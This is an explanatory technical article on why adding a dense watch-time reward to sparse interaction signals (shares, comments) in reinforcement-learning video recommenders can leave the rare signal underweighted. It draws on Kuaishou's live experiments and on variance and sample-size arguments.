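# Combining Frequent and Rare Reward Signals: Why Mixed Rewards and Mixed Advantages Can Fail to Balance Them

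## How does a system learn from a frequent signal and a rare one at the same time?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program receives a numerical reward after each action and learns to favor the actions that brought more reward. Textbook versions have a single reward, but deployed systems often have several, which can arrive at very different rates. Engineers call a signal dense if it comes at nearly every step and sparse if it comes at few. They usually want the system to serve both, but if they simply add the two together, the sparse signal often has almost no effect on what the system learns.

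Short-video apps such as TikTok, YouTube Shorts and China's Kuaishou are the clearest example of systems that receive both frequent and rare signals. The app can record how many seconds a person watched on every view, but people rarely like, share or comment on a video.

### How often each signal arrives

Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRand*, published a month of viewing logs from about 27,000 Kuaishou users, with twelve kinds of feedback for each view. The full log holds 322 million views. Researchers at Kuaishou, Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, worked with 68.1 million samples from the dataset and counted these events:

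| Signal | Events | Share of samples | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 25,693,008 | 37.70% | 3 |
| Like | 1,094,434 | 1.61% | 62 |
| Comment | 163,977 | 0.24% | 416 |
| Hate (negative feedback) | 32,449 | 0.048% | 2,100 |

That comes to about 2,500 views and six comments per user. The click figure needs some care because clicks apply only to the Kuaishou screen that shows thumbnails in two columns, where a viewer must tap a video to start it. On another screen, videos play automatically, and the signal that every video produces is how long the viewer stays.

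Other platforms have a similar gap. Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues (2026), in *VK-LSVD*, released 40.8 billion views from the Russian social network VK. Their totals work out at about 21 seconds watched per view, with a like on 2.87% of views, a share on 0.64% and a dislike on 0.029%. For a sense of what such rates mean in a day, the 347 paid volunteers in *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) watched a median of about 90 videos daily. At KuaiRand's comment rate, a person like that would leave one comment every four or five days. (The volunteers were in fact chattier, at about one comment per 176 views.)

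### From a viewer's reaction to a change in the system

A session runs from the moment the viewer opens the app to the moment they leave. At each step the system has a state, s, which summarizes what the viewer has watched, how they responded, and details such as their device and location. Its action, a, is the video it shows next. In Kuaishou's live system, the action is instead a list of numbers describing the viewer's predicted tastes, and a ranking step then finds the candidate video that fits them best, but the logic is the same.

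The policy is the rule for choosing, expressed as probabilities:

π(a | s) = the probability of showing video a in state s

Suppose only two clips are on offer, one about football and one about cooking, and the policy gives each 0.5.

After each view, the system receives two numbers as rewards. Watch time, l, is the number of seconds watched. Interaction, i, is 1 if the viewer shared, downloaded or commented and 0 otherwise.

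A single reward says little about the rest of the session, so the quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of this reward and all later ones, with the later ones discounted:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If a viewer watches three videos for 20, 5 and 30 seconds and then leaves, the return with γ = 0.95 is 20 + 4.75 + 27.1, or about 51.8 seconds. With γ = 0, the return is 20 seconds, because only the first video counts. As a rule of thumb, rewards much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps away add little to the return, so with γ = 0.95 the return mostly reflects about the next twenty videos.

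No system knows the return in advance. The critic, or value function, is a learned estimate of it:

V(s) = the expected return from state s under the current policy

The critic learns by comparing one prediction with a slightly later one. Before the view, its estimate is V(s). After the view, the actual reward r and the new state s' are known, so r + γV(s') is a better-informed estimate of the same quantity. Each training step adjusts V(s) to reduce the squared difference between the two estimates.

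The same gap also scores the action. The advantage of an action is the amount by which its expected return exceeds what the critic expected from that state on average, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected return after showing video a. Since Q is unknown too, a common stand-in is the one-step advantage:

A = r + γV(s') − V(s)

Suppose V(s) is 100 seconds. The system shows the football clip, the viewer watches 12 seconds, and the critic's estimate for the new state is 96. Then A = 12 + 0.95 × 96 − 100 = 3.2, so the clip did better than expected. If the system shows the cooking clip instead, the viewer might also watch 12 seconds, but the critic's estimate for the new state is only 90, perhaps because people tend to close the app after recipes. Then A = 12 + 85.5 − 100 = −2.5, so the clip did worse than expected. The critic makes it possible to distinguish the two clips, even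 though the viewer watched both for the same time. But the method depends on the critic's accuracy. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) points out that the one-step formula gives the right advantage on average only if the critic is correct, and otherwise biases the learning.

The last piece is the policy-gradient update, which changes the policy's adjustable parameters θ:

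θ ← θ + α · A · ∇ log π(a | s)

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes the action just taken more likely, and α is a small step size. A positive advantage moves the policy in that direction, and a negative one moves it the opposite way. In the simplest version, each clip has one adjustable score, and an exponential formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities. With α = 0.1, showing the football clip and getting A = 3.2 raises its probability from 50% to about 58%. Showing the cooking clip instead and getting A = −2.5 lowers its probability from 50% to about 44%.

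### Three places to join two signals

In this update, the viewer's reaction enters only through A. A second signal can therefore enter before A is computed, in A itself, or afterwards, by acting directly on the policy. Cai, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation*, built one system of each kind and ran them on live traffic. The two systems that added the signals together got fewer shares and comments than the platform's existing ranker.

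Joining upstream gives a mixed reward:

r = l + λi

The weight λ sets how many seconds each interaction counts for. If λ = 10, a 12-second view that ends in a share counts as 22 seconds. The system then treats this total as a single reward, so one critic predicts future seconds and interactions as a single number, and one discount factor applies to both.

Joining at the next point gives a mixed advantage. Each signal gets its own critic and, if the designer wants, its own discount factor:

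A_l = l + γ_l V_l(s') − V_l(s)

A_i = i + γ_i V_i(s') − V_i(s)

A = A_l + λA_i

The Kuaishou experiment used γ_l = 0.95 and γ_i = 0. With γ_i = 0, the interaction advantage A_i reduces to i − V_i(s), where i is 1 if the viewer interacted and 0 if not, and V_i(s) is the predicted chance that they would. The cooking clip had a watch-time advantage of −2.5. Suppose its predicted chance of interaction was 1%. If the viewer shares the clip, A_i is 0.99 and the total advantage with λ = 10 is 7.4, so the total becomes positive. If the viewer does not share it, the total is −2.6, which is close to the watch-time advantage alone.

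These two recipes would give identical advantages if the critics were exact and both signals used the same discount factor, because the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values. The advantages differ when the critics make errors, as real critics do, or when the signals use different discount factors.

Joining at the policy skips the addition of rewards and advantages altogether. Cai and colleagues first train a policy π_i on interactions alone. They then train a second policy for watch time while limiting how far it may drift from the first, where the distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With a single auxiliary policy, the solution to that problem is

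π*(a | s) ∝ π_i(a | s) · exp(A_l / λ)

Here λ is the strength of the pull toward the interaction policy π_i, no longer a weight measured in seconds. Suppose people like to share recipes, so that π_i shows the cooking clip 80% of the time and football 20%. With the watch-time advantages from before (3.2 for football, −2.5 for cooking), λ = 10 keeps the result close to π_i, with football at about 31%, while at λ = 1 watch time dominates and football rises to about 99%.

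### Which signal is the goal?

All three formulas trade the signals off against each other, but none determines which signal should be the main goal. Kuaishou's researchers make watch time the main goal and treat interactions as auxiliary. Cai and colleagues gave several different reasons for this in 2022. Every view produces watch time, and it concerns every user. It reflects attention, which is scarce and which rival apps compete for, whereas a person can share and comment on several platforms at once, so those responses "could be sacrificed mildly". Long-term engagement drives the number of daily users, which in turn drives revenue. Watch time is also dense, so reinforcement learning can accumulate it effectively over a session.

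*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a later Kuaishou recommender that also gives priority to the frequent signal. Its reward is based on playing time, adjusted for video length, because playing time is the densest signal and correlates closely with time spent in the app and with a seven-day measure of user lifetime. Explicit negative feedback, such as a dislike, sets the advantage directly to −1 instead of being added to the playing-time reward.

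These are reasonable business reasons, and the point about density is technically sound, but they don't show that a second of watching is better evidence of what a viewer wanted than a share is. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google on YouTube Shorts, treats likes, dislikes and shares as stronger, though sparse, indicators of preference. It treats watch time as ambiguous, since a long view can come from enjoyment or from passive consumption. The main result of its live test was a 2.67% rise in a measure of viewer enjoyment. Whether to rank watch time above shares is therefore each platform's choice.

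*Recommendation as Generation* (2026) describes a system that generates personalised videos as well as recommending them. The core of its reward is sparse signals, such as clicks and purchases. These are too sparse and too delayed to train on alone, so the system adds dense estimates of engagement from existing ranking models. The reward is a plain sum of real and predicted feedback, so whether the dense estimates remain only a supplement depends on how large their values are.

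In game exploration and robotics this second arrangement is often the natural one. The real goal is to finish the level or put the cup on the shelf, the reward for it arrives once if at all, and a program that starts by acting at random may never see it. Designers therefore add a frequent hint, such as credit for moving the gripper closer to the cup. There is a way to do this that provably leaves the goal alone, which Ng and colleagues worked out in 1999 and which Schulman and colleagues restate. Choose any function Φ of the state, for example minus the distance to the cup, and replace the reward with

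r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Over a whole attempt, the intermediate Φ terms cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. The return changes only by −Φ of the starting state, which no action can affect. The best policy therefore stays the same, and a gripper gains nothing by moving back and forth.

Seconds watched do not have this form. They add up over a session instead of canceling, so a policy that collects more of them can score higher while producing fewer shares. Adding watch time to a reward for sharing therefore changes which policy counts as best, and the size of λ determines by how much.

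## What happened when a video platform mixed the two signals?

The most direct evidence from a live platform comes from an experiment that Cai and colleagues ran at Kuaishou for their 2022 paper. They tested several ranking policies on the app at once, each on a different group of users, and measured total watch time, shares, downloads and comments.

The platform kept 80% of users on its default ranker, a supervised model that takes in descriptions of the viewer and each video and fits the sum of the viewer's responses. Four other groups, each with 5% of users, got different policies trained by reinforcement learning. One policy learned from a mixed reward with a discount factor of 0.95, one from a mixed advantage, and one from interactions alone. The fourth was the two-stage policy. All four used A3C as their base algorithm, a standard method that trains a policy and a critic together. The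 two-stage policy kept about two thirds of the interaction-only policy's gain in shares.

The policies trained on live traffic for a couple of days. The researchers then froze them and compared them within a single day. These are the changes relative to the default ranker:

| Policy trained on | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reward | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
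| Mixed advantage | +0.283% | −1.075% | −0.519% | −0.773% |
| Interactions alone | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |

Both mixed policies raised watch time but increased interactions little or not at all, although they were trained on interactions too. The policy trained without watch time raised shares by 5% and also increased watch time.

Cai and colleagues attribute the first result to sparsity. They argue that interactions are so rare compared with watch time that the policy usually learns only to increase watch time, which can work against the rare signal. They think the interaction-only policy gained watch time because videos that people want to share or download tend to be more interesting.

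### Which differences are large enough to count?

Neither version of the paper reports error bars, but the 2023 conference version by Cai and colleagues gives a rule of thumb that a change of 0.1% in watch time or 1% in interactions is statistically significant on this platform. By that rule, four of the six interaction figures for the mixed policies could be noise. The other two, the mixed reward's loss of comments and the mixed advantage's loss of shares, are only slightly larger than 1%.

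So the test is weak evidence that mixing made interactions worse than they already were, but much better evidence that mixing missed an available gain. The interaction-only and mixed-reward policies differ by 5.7 percentage points in shares and 1.8 points in downloads. Comparing two 5% groups is noisier than comparing a 5% group with the 80% group, by a factor of about 1.4 if users vary equally in each. Even so, the gap in shares is far outside the range of noise, and the gap in downloads is slightly outside it.

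By the same arithmetic, the test can't show which of the two mixed recipes is better. They differ by 0.03 points in watch time and by less than 0.7 points in everything else.

Comments fell in every group that reinforcement learning served. This may be because the interaction signal i counts a share, a download and a comment alike. A policy can raise i by finding videos that people share, and the reward doesn't require it to find videos that people comment on. The 2023 paper instead attributes the drop to a "natural trade-off" between watch time and comments, but that explanation is less simple and fits poorly with the interaction-only policy, which had no watch time in its reward and still gained no comments. If the way i counts interactions explains the drop, we can learn little about sparsity from the comment results.

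The baseline, the default ranker, also fits a sum of responses, so the table compares two mixtures with a third whose weights are unknown. The 5% gain in shares may partly reflect how little weight the default ranker gave to sharing.

### The missing weight

How much weight the mixed policies should have given interactions depends on λ, the number of seconds that one interaction counts for. Neither version of the paper gives the value used in the live test or reports trying a second value there.

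This matters more than it might seem. Compared with the interaction-only policy, the mixed-reward policy brought in 0.19 points more watch time and 5.7 points fewer shares. To see what that trade is worth, borrow the rates from the VK dataset, where an average view lasts about 21 seconds and 0.64% of views lead to a share. The mixed policy then gained about 0.040 seconds per view and lost about 0.00037 shares per view. The two cancel out when

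λ ≈ 0.040 / 0.00037 ≈ 110 seconds per share

If λ was well below 110, the mixed policy earned more total reward than the interaction-only policy did, and giving up the shares was the correct response to the reward. If λ was well above 110, a better policy existed and training failed to find it. Only the second case is a failure of learning. In the first case the designers set a price on sharing and got what they paid for. (The figure is rough. It leaves out downloads and comments, and Kuaishou's own rates surely differ from VK's.)

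So a failure at one unreported weight doesn't show that every weight fails. The 2022 paper argued that a single policy struggles to balance a dense and a sparse response. The 2023 paper drops that argument and says instead that with several auxiliary signals there are too many combinations of weights to search, and that each training run is too slow for a grid search. That is a good practical reason to avoid weights, but a good weight could still exist.

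The design has two further limits. The paper describes one trained policy per recipe, and reinforcement learning can give noticeably different policies when the same training is repeated. A couple of days may also be too short for a signal this rare, in which case the mixed policies would have looked better after a month. The choice of discount factor probably doesn't explain the result, because the mixed-advantage policy treated interactions as immediate rewards, just as the interaction-only policy did, and its shares still fell.

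### Two versions of one experiment

Anyone who looks up this experiment will find two tables that don't match, and the labels are easy to confuse.

In their 2022 paper, Cai and colleagues call the mixed-reward policy A3C and the mixed-advantage policy RCPO-A3C. RCPO stands for reward constrained policy optimization, a 2018 method by Tessler and colleagues that keeps adjusting λ during training to satisfy a constraint. Cai and colleagues held λ fixed because they found it hard in practice to choose a level for the constraint. Their version therefore does not search for a suitable weight, as the original RCPO does.

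The 2023 version repeats the mixed-reward row with the same four numbers but labels it RCPO. It omits the mixed-advantage row and leaves the interaction-only row unchanged. The two-stage row changes slightly without explanation, with watch time going from +0.336% to +0.379%. The 2023 version also describes the 80/5/5/5/5 split as "several buckets".

In the table of live results, "RCPO" means a mixed advantage in the 2022 version and a mixed reward in the conference paper. The only live evidence about mixed advantages is therefore a single row in the 2022 version, and the conference paper, which people are more likely to cite, has none.

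### Later tests at Kuaishou

*OneRec-V2*, Kuaishou's later recommender, provides the closest thing to a follow-up. In the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, Kuaishou compared three ways of training it on live traffic. One group used a reward model, a learned model that scores the system's own candidate videos and fuses several objectives into one number. Another used real viewer feedback, with a reward based mainly on playing time. A hybrid group used both, but kept the two sets of training examples separate. On the main Kuaishou app, the changes relative to the previous system were:

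| Reward | Time in app | Watch time | Likes | Comments | Forwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fused objectives | +0.269% | +0.537% | +6.552% | +15.472% | +12.024% |
| Mainly playing time | +0.299% | +0.610% | +2.435% | +0.944% | +0.803% |
| Hybrid | +0.283% | +0.118% | +7.010% | +8.763% | +5.270% |

Here a fused reward did very well on the rare signals. The comparison with the previous system overstates its benefit, because the new system also had a new architecture, but all three rows share that architecture and can be compared with each other. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), which describes the previous system, treats 0.1% as the threshold of significance for time in the app, Kuaishou's main metric. The three rows are within 0.03 points of each other on that metric, too close to distinguish, but the first two differ by 11 points on forwards.

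Kuaishou's researchers say the hybrid balances time and interactions better, though they deployed a version that used viewer feedback alone, to keep the system simpler. The evidence for a better balance is weak. The hybrid increased time in the app by only 0.014 points more than the fused reward did, which is well within the noise, and its gain in forwards was less than half as large. It did better on likes, and much better on saved videos (+9.7% against +1.9%). On Kuaishou Lite, the lighter version of the app, it did worse than the fused reward on every interaction.

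The later test doesn't contradict the 2022 result, because the two combined different signals. The 2022 sum used raw events, so the interaction term was zero on most views. The later test used a reward model, which scores every candidate video whether or not anyone has commented on it. It shows that a system can combine objectives in one number without neglecting the rare ones.

The same report also shows, apparently unintentionally, how much such results vary. The playing-time configuration appears in two experiments, which the report describes as the same setting and compares with the same previous system. In one, comments on the main app rose by 6.4% and forwards by 3.4%. In the other, they rose by 0.9% and 0.8%. If the change in comments can differ by more than five points with the same reward, a 1.3% loss on one day in 2022 is weak evidence. The 5.7-point gap in shares is stronger evidence,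 because it is about twice the difference in forwards between the two experiments.

In the same report, when Kuaishou trained with the playing-time reward only on videos that its older recommendation pipeline had selected, watch time on the main app rose by 1.1%, while comments fell by 5.0% and forwards by 2.2%. After it added videos that the new system had selected, comments and forwards both rose. The first pattern closely resembles that of the mixed policies of 2022, but in this case the outcome depended on the source of the training examples.

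### Other live tests

A weighted sum can also favor the rare signals. *Future Impact Decomposition in Request-level Recommendations* (2024) describes a one-week live test on a video platform with more than 100 million daily users. The reward was a weighted sum of watch time, likes, follows, saves and comments, with weights between 0.1 and 1. The researchers first converted continuous watch time into discrete levels, like the other signals. Their full method improved the interaction rates, and watch time fell slightly but not significantly. No group had separately trained signals, so the test doesn't show whether separation would have done better.

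Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested the opposite design in *A Model-based Multi-Agent Personalized Short-Video Recommender System*. They gave each signal its own policy and let the watch-time policy use information from the others. After a month of training, a one-day test showed watch time 0.55% higher than with a supervised ranker, follows 1.45% higher and comments 1.28% higher. The two-stage method gained 0.32%, 0.69% and 0.42% in the same test. The paper argues that watch time and interactions often go together because people who comment on a video tend to stay on it longer. The rise in comments is a further reason to doubt that the two naturally conflict. However, the experiment had no mixed-reward group. The winning system also learned from simulated reactions to videos that viewers were never shown, so its lead can't be attributed to separate policies alone.

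YouTube improved its rankings with fixed weights but often had to retune them. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that first launched with its secondary objectives combined using fixed weights. It beat the previous hand-designed formula by 0.21% on a measure of long-term satisfaction (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%). However, adding a feature or changing the model shifted the trade-off between objectives, so the engineers often had to search for new weights. They switched to learning a value for each objective separately and updating the weights automatically. If that experience is typical, a λ that works in one test may stop working after the next update, which makes a single unreported value even harder to interpret.

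In Pinterest's ad system, the second term in a summed reward had a clear effect. The reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025) was the sum of estimated revenue and estimated user value. Removing the user term in a live test exposed a trade-off between revenue and user satisfaction. However, both terms were estimates, so this is another sum that doesn't include a rare raw event.

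Plain sums of raw signals are still in use. *EnhancedRL* (2024) defines its reward as a weighted sum of watching time, views longer than ten seconds, and interactions such as likes and shares. Its designers chose the weights based on how each behavior correlates with the time users spend. A share therefore counts for more if users who share spend more time, so the rare signal serves mainly as a proxy for the frequent one.

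None of these tests repeats the 2022 comparison of a mixed reward, a mixed advantage and a policy trained on the rare signal alone. The closest recent attempt is ByteDance's *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system that arranges products, videos and ads on a shopping page. *OneTrans-GSR* compares adding two rewards directly with computing an advantage for each and adding the advantages, but only offline. A week-long live test replaced only the final steps of the ranking pipeline, which order the items and mix the content types. Sales per user rose by 2.63%, but the test compared the complete new system with the old one, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either way of combining the rewards.

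Another result in the same paper shows why offline comparisons are a poor substitute for live tests. ByteDance trained two policies that differed only in how the reward was scored, one with a single reward model and the other with a group of three. Offline, the policy trained with the single model looked better, with an estimated sales gain of 33.7% against 28.7%. But when ByteDance ran both policies with real shoppers, the one trained with the group did better, raising sales per user by 2.63% against 1.41%.

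## Why does the rare signal have so little influence on what is learned?

The Kuaishou test did not show whether the mixed policies failed to learn about sharing or correctly followed a reward that assigned little value to it. Cai and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a rare response is "weakened" when a system simply adds it to a frequent one, and people often say that the frequent signal drowns out the rare one. That description covers three different problems. The rare term may be numerically small next to the frequent one. Chance variation in the frequent signal may hide the rare signal's effect on the total. Or there may be too few rare events to learn from, which would be a problem even without the frequent signal. Giving the rare term a larger weight solves the first problem and reduces the second, but it can't produce more rare events.

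### Why averages don't matter

It seems natural to compare two signals by how much each adds to the reward on average. But adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change what the policy learns. Suppose the football clip and the cooking clip both gain 13 seconds. The two probabilities must sum to 1, so the system can't raise both, and the extra pushes cancel. For any constant c,

Σ π(a | s) · c · ∇ log π(a | s) = c · ∇ Σ π(a | s) = c · ∇ 1 = 0

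where the sums run over all actions a. Subtracting the critic's prediction, or any other baseline that doesn't depend on the action, therefore leaves the average update unchanged, as Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, also point out. The baseline's job is to take the constant part out of each individual update, which makes the updates less erratic.

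Once the averages are removed, only differences between rewards remain. The standard deviation, σ, measures the size of these differences and is roughly the typical distance of a reward from the average. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that σ limits how fast a language model can learn from a prompt. The average gradient for the prompt is at most a constant times σ^(2/3), where the constant depends on the length of the answer and on the network. The average reward doesn't appear in the formula, so a model whose answers are all equally bad learns almost nothing. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a large σ doesn't guarantee a large gradient.

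Adam, the usual optimizer, does not correct for this. It divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradients, so multiplying the whole reward by ten makes little difference. But it divides the combined gradient, so the proportions within it stay the same. The experiments by Razin and colleagues used Adam, and prompts with little spread still contributed little. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern on 57 Atari games. Rescaling the errors made no meaningful difference to a network that predicted one return, mainly because Adam already handled the scale, but it helped a great deal when one network predicted ten returns of different sizes.

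### How closely does the sum follow each signal?

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) worked out how much each reward counts in a sum under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method for training language models. GRPO samples several answers to one prompt and adds up the rewards for each answer. It then scores each answer by subtracting the group's average total from the answer's total and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

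Let R = R₁ + … + R_K be the total of K rewards, with standard deviation σ, and let σ_i be the standard deviation of reward i alone. The advantage is A = (R − mean of R)/σ. Subtracting a mean doesn't affect a covariance, so

Cov(R_i, A) = Cov(R_i, R₁ + … + R_K) / σ = (σ_i² + X_i) / σ

Here σ_i² is the covariance of R_i with itself, and X_i is the sum of its covariances with all the other rewards. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations. The advantage has a standard deviation of 1, which leaves

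Corr(R_i, A) = (σ_i² + X_i) / (σσ_i)

This formula is Theorem 1 of the paper. It is exact for an infinitely large group, but in a real group of eight answers the correlation varies from group to group. If the rewards are uncorrelated, X_i is zero and the formula reduces to σ_i/σ, whose square is the reward's share of the total variance. Dividing by σ doesn't change a correlation, so the formula also describes an ordinary mixed reward in which the baseline is a constant.

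Here is an illustrative example for video. Take watch time with a mean of 13 seconds and a standard deviation of 15 seconds, and comments on 0.24% of views. The comment rate is KuaiRand's, and the mean is close to the watch-time scores that Cai and colleagues reported in their 2023 offline tests. The standard deviation of watch time is an assumption, and so is the independence of the two signals. An event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which for comments is about 0.049. With λ = 1, the sum's standard deviation is still almost exactly 15, so its correlation with comments is 0.049/15, or about 0.003. Other weights give:

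| λ (seconds per comment) | Comments' average contribution per view | Sum's correlation with comments | Sum's correlation with watch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0024 s | 0.003 | >0.999 |
| 10 | 0.024 s | 0.03 | 0.999 |
| 307 | 0.74 s | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 5,417 | 13 s | 0.998 | 0.06 |

Weighting comments by 307 gives the two terms equal spread (15/0.049), while weighting them by about 5,400 gives the terms equal average contributions (13/0.0024). An engineer who wants comments and watch time to add the same average number of points per view would choose 5,400, but then almost all the variation in the sum would come from comments.

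The two weights differ so much because a rare event's standard deviation is large relative to its mean. Watch time's standard deviation is 1.15 times its mean. For comments, which are nearly always 0 and occasionally 1, the ratio is 20.4, so the weights differ by a factor of about 18 (20.4 / 1.15). The ratio for a rare event with probability p is roughly 1/√p, so the gap widens as events get rarer. For KuaiRand's "hate" signal, which occurs in 0.048% of views, the factor would be about 40.

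### Spread is partly chance

Two rewards with equal spread don't necessarily have equal influence. A reward's spread comes partly from differences between actions and partly from differences in how people respond to the same action. Only the differences between actions push the policy in a consistent direction.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied reward models that give the same answer the same score every time, so all the spread in scores comes from differences between answers. They proved that when this spread is small, the training objective is nearly flat and learning is slow, even if the reward model ranks every answer correctly. They also warned against confusing this spread with the noise in estimates of the gradient. In viewer feedback, chance adds to the spread, and for a rare event it accounts for nearly all of it.

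Suppose viewers watch the football clip for 14 seconds on average and comment on 0.12% of views, while they watch the cooking clip for 12 seconds and comment on 0.36%. The difference between the clips accounts for about 0.06% of the variance in comments, and the rest is luck. The average update depends on the difference in expected reward. Watch time favors football by 2 seconds, and comments favor cooking by 0.0024λ seconds. At λ = 10, the comments add 0.024 seconds to cooking's advantage, so the policy moves toward football. At λ = 307, the weight that gives both rewards equal spread, they add 0.74 seconds, and the policy still moves toward football. It moves toward cooking only if λ is above about 833.

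Size alone causes this problem. No amount of extra data would change the outcome, because the reward for football really is higher.

### How watch time hides the difference

Now suppose viewers watch both clips for 13 seconds on average, so that only the comment rates differ. Any positive weight makes cooking the better choice, but the system still has to detect this from noisy totals. A common standard is that the difference between two averages should be at least twice its standard error, the typical error from sampling. Writing σ_l and σ_i for the standard deviations of watch time and comments, and Δ = 0.0024 for the difference in comment rates, the number of views needed per clip is

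n = 8σ_l² / (λ²Δ²) + 8σ_i² / Δ²

The σ_l term comes from chance variation in watch time and shrinks as λ grows. The σ_i term comes from chance variation in comments and doesn't depend on λ. The system needs about 3.1 million views of each clip at λ = 10 and about 6,600 at λ = 307. However large λ is, the number never falls below about 3,300, which is what the system would need if it used comments alone.

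In this example, a weight of 10 makes learning from comments almost a thousand times slower than necessary, although the reward ranks the clips correctly. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) describes the general problem. When the system can't influence part of the reward, that part adds variation that slows learning. This applies to part of watch time, since a viewer whose bus arrives will put the phone away whichever clip is playing.

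A good critic reduces the noise by subtracting the part of watch time that it can predict from the viewer's history. Real systems may therefore have less noise than the 15 seconds assumed here, but no critic can predict chance events like the bus. In a small simulation by Ichihara and colleagues, three rewards ranked 50 actions identically on average and differed mainly in noise, yet GRPO learned the less noisy ones slowly or not at all. A conflict between goals can't explain this failure, because all three rewards had the same ranking.

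### Too few events

The 3,300 views in the example are a minimum for an unusually easy case, in which one clip gets three times as many comments as the other. Detecting smaller differences takes far more data. To estimate average watch time with a standard error of 1% of the mean, a system needs (15/0.13)², or about 13,300 views. To estimate the comment rate with the same relative precision, it needs about 4.2 million.

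Those 4.2 million views contain about 10,000 comments, and any other rare signal would require the same number of events. The relative error of a rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of events, regardless of the number of views. KuaiRand contains plenty of comments for estimating the overall rate, but only about six per user, so an estimate of one user's comment rate has a relative error of about 40%. An estimate of the same user's average watch time, based on about 2,500 views, has an error of about 2%.

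Raising λ doesn't help. If a comment counts for 307 seconds, the average contribution of comments and its standard error both rise by a factor of 307, so the relative error stays the same. Wang (2020) proved a similar result in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*. In logistic regression, a standard method of predicting yes-or-no outcomes, the precision of the estimates depends on the number of events rather than the number of observations. An analyst can discard most of the non-events without losing precision, as long as those that remain far outnumber the events. Copying the events, which resembles giving them a larger weight, can make the estimates less precise. Wang's proof doesn't cover reinforcement learning, but Kuaishou's interaction critic has a very similar task.

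Evidence that rarity matters separately from scale also comes from language models. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, analyzed GDPO, a variant of GRPO that gives every reward the same spread within each group of answers before adding them. A reward can teach the model something only if it differs between answers in the group. They call the fraction of groups in which this happens the active-group density. Under idealized conditions, the sum of a reward's squared advantages over a batch is

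E = B · d · (G − 1)

where B is the number of prompts, G the number of answers per prompt, and d the active-group density. Even after GDPO has equalized the spreads, a reward that differs in a tenth as many groups supplies a tenth as much of this quantity.

For a yes-or-no reward with probability p, the density (the chance that a group of G answers contains both outcomes) is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. At KuaiRand's comment rate, only about 1.9% of groups of eight would contain a comment. In the other 98%, every answer has a comment advantage of zero, so increasing its weight has no effect. Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier finding that modest changes to GDPO's weights didn't reliably change which objective the model learned first.

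One experiment tested the role of density by varying the group size from 4 to 32 while keeping the total at 2,048 answers per training step. With larger groups, a reward for correct formatting differed within more groups, and models learned the format sooner. Since the total stayed the same, extra data can't explain the improvement. But larger groups also provide a more accurate average for comparison, so density may be only part of the explanation.

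### One critic for both signals

A mixed reward also affects the critic, which has to predict future seconds and comments as a single number and is trained to minimize the squared error of that prediction. This would do no harm with unlimited data and a large enough network. In practice, the critic has limited training, and the largest errors affect it most.

Suppose expected watch time typically varies by 5 seconds between viewers, and the chance of commenting by half a percentage point. At λ = 10, that half point changes the expected reward as much as 0.05 seconds of watch time. Learning who watches longer can lower the critic's average squared error by 25, while learning who comments can lower it by only 0.0025. Because the first reduction is ten thousand times larger, the critic usually fits watch time first. Even then, a very small remaining error of 0.05 seconds in predicted watch time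 would be as large as the typical variation from commenting. Separate critics avoid this competition, but they don't add any comments to the data.

*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) describes the same imbalance in a program that learned many video games at once. Updates to both the critic and the policy grow in proportion to the size of the returns, which depends on how large the rewards are, how often they arrive, and how well the program already plays. A common fix was to clip every reward to between −1 and 1. Clipping limits the size of each reward but not its frequency, so some games could still have far more influence than others.

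Evidence from recommendation is less clear. Cai and colleagues (2023) trained a mixed-reward policy with one critic on KuaiRand and estimated its performance from the logs. Compared with a policy that imitated the logged recommendations, it raised likes and comments by about 12.5% each, but it also raised the rate of "hate" responses by 28%. They attribute this increase to dense signals dominating the single critic. That may be right, but comments are also rare, and the mixed policy scored highest on comments among the baselines. The hate figure also rests on an estimated two or three events per 10,000 views, so it may be quite noisy.

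### What happens between comments

At KuaiRand's rate, a comment occurs about once in 416 views. On the other 415, an accurate interaction critic with a discount factor of 0 gives an advantage of −0.0024. With λ = 10, this changes the total advantage by −0.024 seconds, while the watch-time advantage is often 10 or 15 seconds in either direction. For hundreds of updates in a row, the policy learns almost exclusively from watch time. When a comment does occur, it adds about 10 seconds, which is less than an ordinary fluctuation in watch time.

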